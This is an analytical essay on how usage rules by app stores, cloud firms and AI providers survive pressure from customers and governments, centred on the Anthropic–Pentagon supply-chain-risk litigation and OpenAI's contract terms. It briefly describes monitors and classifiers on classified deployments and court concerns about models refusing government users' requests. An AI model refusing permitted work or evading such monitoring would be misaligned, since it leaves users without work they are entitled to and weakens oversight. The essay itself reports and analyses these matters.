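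Apple also made developers publish a label stating what data their apps collect. Of the apps labelled as collecting no data, 80 per cent contained at least one tracking library and 69 per cent contacted a tracking company as soon as they started. Many of these developers probably mislabelled their apps by mistake, since they often don't know what data their libraries collect. A manager who attests to human review may similarly not know how staff handle their files.

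Even with these gaps, the permission rule seems to have helped people. It applied to iPhones but not Android phones, so Bian and colleagues could compare American postcodes where iPhones were more and less common. Where the share of iPhone users was ten percentage points higher, complaints to the federal consumer finance regulator fell by an extra 6.1 per cent after the change. The drop was concentrated in frauds that depend on stolen personal data. Areas with more iPhones differ in other ways, but complaints had not been diverging before April 2021. The researchers roughly estimate that the policy prevented $274 million a year in fraud losses.

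Advertising companies had predicted that developers would suffer badly. In *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023) found that the number of apps in Apple's store dipped because fewer new apps arrived, not because existing ones left, and then quickly recovered. They also found a modest fall in the use of advertising code, whereas Kollnig's team found almost no change in tracking libraries. Both studies can be right, since Kollnig's covers only apps that existed before the change. Developers disliked the rule but stayed, presumably because they couldn't reach iPhone owners anywhere else.

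Apple had a commercial interest in keeping the rule. Its definition of tracking covers only data combined from different companies, so most of its own advertising is exempt, and its share of the iPhone advertising market tripled, according to early reports. Competition authorities in France and Italy fined Apple €150 million and €98.6 million respectively. In August 2026 Germany's cartel office closed its investigation after finding that Apple gave its own apps more favourable consent prompts (Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*). Under commitments that run for seven years, Apple must make the prompt for other companies' apps neutral in almost all EU countries. In Germany, Apple will remove the warning hand and the word "tracking", according to PPC Land (2026). Apps must still ask for consent, though more users may now give it.

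### High-cost loans on Google Play

Google's rules on loan apps are a closer parallel to human oversight, because the worst harm happens where the store can't see it. Some lenders in poorer countries copy a borrower's contacts from the phone, then threaten to tell family and friends that the borrower is a fraudster. Google can't read those messages, so it regulates features of the app. It bans personal loans that borrowers must repay in full within 60 days. It also bans loan apps from requesting eight permissions, including access to contacts, photographs and precise location. (A permission is an entry in a file inside the app that lists what it wants to use on the phone.)

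Google enforced the 60-day rule poorly at first. Reuters' *Some lending apps thrive on India's Google Play despite policy violations* (2021) found at least ten Indian apps that broke it, with millions of downloads in total. Google removed four after Reuters flagged them. One, StuCred, returned after it dropped its 30-day loan. Inc42's *Google Removes 4 Indian Loan Apps From Play Store Over Short-Term Loans* reports that at least six others stayed in the store, some offering loans as short as seven days.

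Larger removals followed. India's government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that Google reviewed between 3,500 and 4,000 loan apps from April 2021 to July 2022 and removed or suspended more than 2,500. Google took down more than 2,200 others between September 2022 and August 2023. The government did not say how many of these came from lenders Google had already removed. But Google had to take down almost as many apps the second time, so the removals were not keeping such apps out for long.

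*The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) checked loan apps in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines against Google's list of banned permissions. Of 342 apps that national regulators had approved, 147 (43 per cent) requested at least one banned permission. Requesting a permission doesn't prove misuse, but when the researchers ran 148 suspicious apps on a test phone, 37 began sending out sensitive data as soon as they opened, before the user had registered. Google removed 93 apps after the researchers reported their findings.

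Google could have found these violations itself, since the permissions are listed in a file that every developer submits. Akanji and colleagues conclude that Google relies heavily on developers' own declarations and on complaints. A provider that doesn't look for breaches it could easily detect is unlikely to look hard for ones that take more effort to find, such as a skipped review.

Some lenders followed Google's rule but found another way to learn whom borrowers knew. In Nigeria, 26 approved apps broke national rules but not Google's. Most of them asked for access to the phone's call log, which is not on Google's list. A call log is as effective as a contact list at showing whom the borrower talks to.

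According to Google, a lender in India must now hold a licence and appear on the central bank's public list before it can submit a personal loan app. Screening lenders in advance, instead of pursuing bad ones later, makes it harder for them to return under a new name, but only because a public authority keeps the list. A licence is not enough by itself, since all 147 offending apps in the other five countries had a regulator's approval.

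### When governments use the store

Governments have used companies' control over app stores to get rid of apps they dislike. In 2017 China required providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round its internet censorship, to hold a licence. Apple later told two US senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store that year. It said it would rather not have removed them but had to follow local law.

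In Russia, allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had an app that told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party in their district. Apple and Google removed it on 17 September 2021, the first day of the parliamentary election, after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. The app was useful only during the three days of voting, so there was no time for an appeal.

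The United States government has had an app removed without a law or a court order. ICEBlock let people report sightings of immigration agents to other users nearby, and its developer said it had more than a million users. On 2 October 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, demanded that Apple remove the app, saying it put agents in danger. Apple removed it the same day, relying on its own rules about objectionable content. The developer sued Bondi and other officials that December, arguing that the government had coerced Apple into suppressing lawful speech.

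Apple's broad rule against objectionable content gave it a contractual reason to do what the government wanted, without Congress having to vote on whether such apps should be legal. AI usage policies also contain broad terms that an official could cite to get a use stopped. A narrow rule, such as one requiring a qualified person to review insurance refusals, is much harder to use for another purpose.

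Apple's removals had more effect than Google's because Android users could still install Navalny's app from a file on the web, while iPhone users had no comparable option. Developers accepted Apple's privacy rule because they, too, had no comparable way to reach iPhone users outside Apple's store.

### Google's checks outside its own store

Developers can avoid any rule that Google imposes through its official store by having users sideload an app, which means installing it from outside the store. Many of the loan apps that Akanji's team describes are also available through lenders' websites, social media and sites that host app files.

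In August 2025 Google announced that Android developers would have to prove their identity even if they never use its app store. The checks took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. They apply on phones and tablets that Google has certified to carry its own apps. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, gives January 2027 as the date for the rest of the world. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that the checks will eventually cover apps from every source.

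After an outcry from independent developers, Google kept a way for people to install unverified apps, but they must go through several steps and wait 24 hours. The delay is meant to stop fraudsters who phone victims and talk them into installing an app immediately. It would do little to stop someone who badly wants an app, and perhaps not much to stop a borrower who needs money within days.

The checks have been running for two months in four countries, which is too short to tell whether they reduce abuse. They should make it harder for a lender that Google has banned to return quickly, unless it can find someone else to register. Like KYC checks on AI customers, they verify identity but not behavior. They also create a register of developers' names, which may worry developers of apps like ICEBlock.

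Google can attempt this because its software runs on the phone no matter where an app comes from. AI companies have no such control over a customer who switches to an open-weight model.

### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of President Trump. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google and Apple removed its app. Late on 10 January, Amazon, which hosted the whole service, suspended its account. Amazon said it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence and that Parler could not keep up with such posts. Parler sued, but on 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service.

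Parler came back on 15 February with SkySilk, a small hosting company in Los Angeles, after about five weeks offline. The move was harder because other suppliers had dropped Parler at the same time, and five weeks is a long time for a social network whose users can go elsewhere. Even so, Amazon's ban mainly made Parler change hosts and did not make it moderate its posts. In 2022, Parler's owner bought a cloud company.

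Apple won more concessions from Parler than Amazon did. It controlled access to iPhone users, which Parler couldn't get elsewhere, and it told Parler what to change to return to the App Store. Apple let the app return in May 2021 after Parler agreed that the iPhone version would hide posts Parler had labelled as hate. Parler complied only as far as Apple could check, and the same posts remained available on its website.

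### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, after a review found preliminary evidence to support the reports, the company disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used (TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* (2025)), a step few American technology companies have taken against a friendly country's army.

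The unit had probably moved the recordings by then. A *Guardian* report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says that the unit appeared to have moved them out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon, which did not comment. Red Hot Cyber and some others say the transfer was completed, but the *Guardian*'s sources mentioned only a plan.

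Microsoft took seven weeks to act, although account bans seem stronger than treaties because a provider can impose them the same day. It also relied on journalists for the evidence. In May 2025, it had said that an earlier review found no sign that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines. The later review examined Microsoft's business records because the company's privacy commitments prevented it from examining the customer's data. AI providers have made similar commitments to many of their business customers.

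The ban was also narrow. A spokesperson for No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group started by Microsoft employees, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the "vast majority" of the company's contract with the Israeli military remained intact (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. Microsoft did enforce a published rule against a powerful customer, which is more than many people expected, but evidence that the surveillance stopped is hard to find.

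### The Nimbus contract

Some customers are important enough to settle the question in advance. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. According to leaked finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract, Israel made two unusual demands, and both companies accepted them:

- They may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaks their terms of service. The Wire, which republished +972's account of the documents, says that Israel expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the occupied territories.
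- They must secretly signal to Israel if a foreign court obtains its data and forbids them to reveal it. The signal is a payment whose amount matches the country's dialling code, so an order from an American court would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels.

The *Guardian* also reports that the ban on suspending service covers security services and military units. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

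Google's public description is quite different. It told The Intercept (2024) that the ministries using Nimbus agree to comply with its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Both accounts could be accurate if the ministries promised to follow the policy and Google promised not to cut them off for breaking it. The policy would still exist, but Google would have given up its main means of enforcing it. EFF, an American digital rights group, complained in April 2026 that Google had declined to clear up the contradiction.

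If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon, and if Nimbus covers that storage, then Amazon has agreed not to withdraw service as Microsoft did. The Pentagon sought a similar promise from Anthropic when it demanded use for "all lawful purposes." Anyone assessing a provider's usage policy should therefore also ask to see its largest government contracts, although these are usually secret.

### The International Criminal Court leaves Microsoft

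Other customers respond to the risk by leaving before a provider cuts them off. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's investigation of Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but did not dispute that Khan had been disconnected.

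In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The court was reacting to the US government's power over Microsoft, as one would expect from Farrell and Newman's theory of chokepoints. Microsoft had not broken any promise to the court, and no usage policy was involved.

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. This is a milder version of what Israel obtained through Nimbus. As customers come to fear being cut off, suppliers must promise not to cut them off if they want to keep their business. Such promises could eventually cover cutoffs under the supplier's own rules as well as those ordered by governments.

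The move away from American companies is still small. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's software in October 2025, partly to save money. But that year Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and European companies about 15 per cent. Email and word processing are much easier to replace than a frontier AI model, so fear of a cutoff may take longer to affect AI providers, or may push customers towards weaker models they can run themselves.

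### Which rules lasted

| Rule or ban | Applied to | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's permission prompt | App developers | Since April 2021, with changes for the EU |
| Apple's ban on fingerprinting | Developers and advertising companies | Some broke it for months after a report to Apple |
| Google's limits on loan apps | Small lenders | In force for years, with widespread breaches in 2025 |
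| Amazon's ban on Parler | A medium-sized company | About five weeks, until it found another host |
| Microsoft's ban on some services | A military unit | Still in place when last reported, but the data had apparently left |
| Google's and Amazon's terms under Nimbus | A government | The companies reportedly gave up the power to suspend |

Apple's prompt lasted because it had three advantages that rarely occur together: the phone enforces it, developers can't reach iPhone users any other way, and Apple profits from it. An AI provider's software can also enforce a rule that an agent must wait for a person's approval before sending a refusal letter, but the customer can buy another agent, and the provider may lose sales by insisting on the rule.

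The customer's size mattered as much as the rule's design. Thousands of app developers accepted terms they hated, whereas Israel rewrote the terms before it signed. A provider's human-review requirement could therefore work reasonably well on the housing-benefit firm, which can't negotiate, but fail with the defence ministries that the Geneva talks were about.

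## Whether a provider's rule survives a government that rejects it

Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems. Two courts have since reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon acted lawfully. The lawsuits revealed emails and contract terms that usually stay secret, so this dispute shows more clearly than most what happens when a government rejects a provider's rule.

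### Terms the Pentagon had accepted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts both sides accept. The usage policy for this work was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

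The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, and he told the Pentagon in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

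On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause into all the department's contracts to buy AI services. After that, the department could not exempt Anthropic without reversing a published policy.

### Three days in February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

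Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a company that supplied boots to the army from using Claude even for work unrelated to its military contracts, such as answering customers' emails.

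On 2 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, signed the memorandum that described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That same day, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. It had a reason to make these estimates large, but more than a hundred business customers did contact it with worries about the ban, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

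### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 covers sensitive military information systems. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, lets federal agency heads exclude risky technology, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review such an exclusion. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

| | Lin's court in California | D.C. Circuit |
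|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
| Request to suspend the measures | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
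| The Pentagon's motive | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Required before the penalty | Sufficient afterwards |

The difference in wording mattered. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applied the broader definition in section 4713, under which a supplier can be a risk if it might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

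According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that they were irrelevant. Anthropic had argued that it could not turn Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, each shaped by Anthropic's training.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions of the law suggest it had other threats in mind.

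### Whether the Pentagon was punishing speech

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. Their views on free speech are harder to reconcile.

Anthropic had to show Lin that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found that it had not proved this. The limits had been in force for two years without complaint, and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth and Trump announced their measures the day after Amodei's public refusal, and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance".

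The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential.

Lin seems right about the wider measures. Banning Claude at the housing finance agency or a boot factory does nothing to make a military system more reliable, so a wish to punish Anthropic explains the ban better. The exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems is harder to judge. Hegseth had made the clause compulsory in January, before Amodei's public refusal, and a department that can't get the terms it wants has an ordinary reason to drop a supplier.

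In the majority's view, the Pentagon needed a security designation instead of just buying another model because contractors had built Claude into their own products, and Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining each use. Lin, by contrast, found nothing in the record showing which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

### Where the case stands

The designation under the 2018 law is still in force. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, a period that ended around the start of September.

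The designation is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The law firm Jones Walker explains that it bars Anthropic from being a contractor or subcontractor on the military systems it covers. A government lawyer confirmed in court that contractors can still use Claude Code under an ordinary licence to write software for the Pentagon. After Lin's March order, the administration also allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

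On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's August ruling. The government's appeal against her March order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

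### What Anthropic could see on a classified network

While its contract was in force, Anthropic had no way to check whether the military respected the two limits. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores or the prompts, and the monitor can't block anything, unlike the classifiers on the commercial service. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

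Anthropic trains a model and delivers it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the model before approving it for use. After that, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change how Claude behaves, the company would have to train a replacement, which would go through the same tests.

Suppose an analyst on a classified network asked Claude to go through a million Americans' phone records and list likely protesters. A commercial customer who made the same request might trigger a classifier and lose their account within a day. Anthropic would learn of the classified request only if somebody told it, and even then it couldn't switch Claude off, though it could complain, sue or decline to deliver the next model.

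A provider that can't see the network has few ways of finding a breach other than asking what the military is doing, and even asking carried a risk. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working.

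Training is the only form of enforcement that works when the provider can't see how its model is used, because a model trained to refuse a task will refuse it on any network. This worried the D.C. Circuit. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail. But the example the government cited most often in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

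Trained refusals can stop a model from suggesting targets, but they can't enforce a rule requiring human review, because that review happens after the model has answered.

### OpenAI's contract clause

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two sound like Anthropic's limits, but the contract language OpenAI published is much weaker on weapons.

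The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but bars it from using them to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because the Pentagon sets Department policy, it writes part of the rule that limits it. The clause does not prohibit this use where no law, regulation or policy requires human control.

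Take the earlier example of an army that wants software to attack radar vehicles within limits set by a commander. The vehicles' crews could be killed, so Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would apply. The result under OpenAI's clause depends on Pentagon policy:

| What Pentagon policy requires | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Forbids the weapon to attack on its own | Forbids it too |
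| A commander sets the limits, and the weapon then attacks on its own | Forbids this | Probably allows it |
| No human control | Forbids this | Allows it, unless a law, a regulation or an older policy still applies |

Current US policy requires appropriate human judgment, which is closest to the second row. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a policy requiring "judgment" never requires "control", and on that reading the clause would have almost no effect on weapons.

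The contract likewise bars the model from taking over other high-stakes decisions that need a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities". If no law or regulation required a person to approve the rejection of soldiers' compensation claims, this clause would not stop the Pentagon from letting software reject the claims automatically.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit on autonomous weapons by rewriting its policy. The published text supports this only in part. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons with a date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the wording on human control has no date. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the limit is whatever the Pentagon chose to require in 2023.

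On 2 March, OpenAI announced additions to the contract that made the surveillance terms firmer. They rule out deliberately tracking Americans with personal data bought from commercial sources, a kind of surveillance that older laws may not cover. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

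### Whether technical safeguards protect more than a policy

OpenAI also cites safeguards beyond the clause. It contends that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, because Anthropic and others relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI keeps its models on cloud servers instead of installing them on devices such as drones, and it runs its own safety software on those servers, including classifiers that it can update. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the government.

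OpenAI's arrangement addresses a weakness in Anthropic's. If OpenAI's classifiers can examine requests on the classified network, and its cleared staff can investigate what they flag, the company has some chance of noticing an analyst who uses phone records in a way its rules prohibit.

The argument is less convincing on weapons. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but one with a working link could send pictures to a server and get a target back. A classifier might notice those requests, but it wouldn't show whether a soldier had approved the target, which is what the clause depends on.

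Relying on cleared staff also has limits, because they need the Pentagon's permission to be there and presumably can't tell the public, or even colleagues without clearance, what they saw. OpenAI claimed in February that it could independently verify that the military kept to the company's limits, but its later principles for government work are more cautious about how much it can see.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates a further difficulty for OpenAI. The majority worried that a supplier might make a model stop working, and OpenAI is much better placed to do that than Anthropic was, because it runs and updates software that can block requests. The Pentagon agreed to this arrangement and has no reason to object while it is happy with the results. But if the two came into conflict, OpenAI's safeguards would fit the majority's definition of a supply-chain risk at least as well as Anthropic's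 did. Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. The Pentagon would then be looking for another supplier, as it was with Anthropic.

### Who else accepted the Pentagon's terms

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns or would have a veto. Lin's account of the meeting doesn't name these vendors. Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, so any provider that has signed a new one has probably accepted the same clause, perhaps with additions like OpenAI's.

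OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company and hoped that Anthropic would consider them. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. Some OpenAI and Google employees personally filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. None of this kept Anthropic's limits in force, because the Pentagon needed only one capable supplier to accept its terms.

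### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic showed that a provider can refuse the US government. It kept both limits, and the government did not carry out its threat to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. But Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. Even a complete victory in court would therefore remove the penalties against Anthropic without restoring the limits on the Pentagon's use of AI.

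Anthropic's limits never bound the military the way a law would. While Anthropic was a supplier, it couldn't see whether the Pentagon observed them. Once the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, the limits no longer applied to its work. The Pentagon didn't necessarily go on to do what Anthropic had forbidden. According to OpenAI, the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

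Refusing gave Anthropic some bargaining power because the government still wanted its models. In April, weeks after the ban, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. A provider with a clearly better model can therefore put the government at a disadvantage by refusing, at least until a competitor catches up.

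The US government could also hurt Anthropic in ways that most governments can't. It buys a lot of software and can put pressure on thousands of contractors, and Anthropic is an American company. If a small country's defence ministry had made the same demand, Anthropic could have refused with little harm to itself, though the ministry could still have bought from another provider.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may reach beyond the military, since other agency heads can also use the 2018 law. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. An agency would still have to find that excluding a provider was necessary for national security. The border authorities might try to make that finding against a company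 that insisted on human review of asylum refusals, but a housing department would have a much harder time doing so.

A new weapons treaty probably would not have changed the outcome, because the United States could have declined to join. An act of Congress would have applied to the Pentagon no matter which company's model it used.

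## Whether competing providers will keep the same rules

Anthropic lost a customer by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but this didn't limit what the Pentagon could buy, because another capable supplier accepted those terms. A provider that insists on human review could lose an insurer or a city to a rival in the same way. Whether its rivals also insist on human review depends largely on what each could gain by dropping the requirement.

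### Why one firm's rule fails

Suppose two providers, A and B, share a market that yields $100 million a year in profit, and both refuse to serve customers who skip human review. Each earns $50 million. Most customers would rather not pay for reviewers, so if A drops the rule alone, it takes $30 million of B's business. Dropping the rule also costs a provider $10 million a year in lawsuits and scandals. These hypothetical numbers give the following profits, in millions of dollars a year:

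| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| A drops the rule | A 70, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

A earns more by dropping the rule whatever B does. It earns 70 instead of 50 if B keeps the rule, and 40 instead of 20 if B drops it. B has the same incentives, so both drop the rule and each earns 40, although each would have earned 50 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

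The example assumes the market has a fixed size. If dropping the rule attracted customers who would otherwise not buy AI, both providers might earn more without it. They would then have no commercial reason to want a common rule, and somebody else would have to impose one.

In a July statement, senior employees of several leading laboratories acknowledged a similar "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Security Boulevard predicts that the same pressure will weaken usage policies, since a company that relaxes its limits can take business from one that doesn't. This prediction is right if the payoffs are like those in the table, but the payoffs can change.

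### What can keep a rule in place

Provider A might keep the rule if it expects B to drop the rule once A does. By dropping it, A would gain 20 in the first year and then lose 10 in every later year, so the gain would be gone by the end of the third year. But this deters A only if B would notice, and government contracts are often secret. If B took three years to find out, A would gain 60 before it lost anything. The threat is also weak against a single huge contract, because a one-off gain of 200 would take 20 years of such losses to cancel.

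Customers can also reward a provider for keeping the rule by moving business to it from one that dropped it. Suppose they would move $25 million. If B keeps the rule, A would earn $45 million by dropping it and $50 million by keeping it. In this example, any amount above $20 million makes keeping the rule more profitable for A, even if B has already dropped it.

Urwin (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here’s Why* that Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States shortly after news of the Pentagon dispute broke. The surge is good evidence that a refusal can attract users, but the article dates from 10 March, 11 days after Trump's order, which is too early to show whether the new users stayed. A download chart also doesn't show how many of them paid or gave up ChatGPT.

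Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic would need about 420,000 extra subscribers to stay for a full year at $20 a month to replace $100 million of that. But it told the court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and replacing even $2 billion would take more than 8 million such subscribers.

Users can only reward providers for rules they have heard about. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance make headlines, but few people are likely to change chatbots over a rule about how an insurer's staff review claims. Employees may pay closer attention. Urwin notes that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a petition asking their companies to take Anthropic's position, and a company that is short of researchers has a reason to listen to them.

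A penalty for dropping the rule works much like a reward for keeping it. With a penalty of 25, A would again earn 45 by dropping the rule alone. A legislature could impose such a penalty on every provider under its jurisdiction. Antitrust law would make it much harder for providers to impose one on each other.

### Which rules have loosened

Providers have mostly loosened their military rules since 2024. They have loosened some rules for ordinary customers and tightened others, but Anthropic and OpenAI still require human review of certain decisions.

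| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its general ban on military use but keeps a ban on weapons | Looser |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to develop AI for weapons | Looser |
| March 2026 | OpenAI adds limits on surveillance to its Pentagon contract | Stricter |
| November 2026 | Anthropic requires customers to tell the person affected by a decision about the AI | Stricter |
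| November 2026 | Anthropic no longer requires a reviewer for automatically published media | Looser |
| November 2026 | OpenAI requires prior approval for security and police customers | Stricter |

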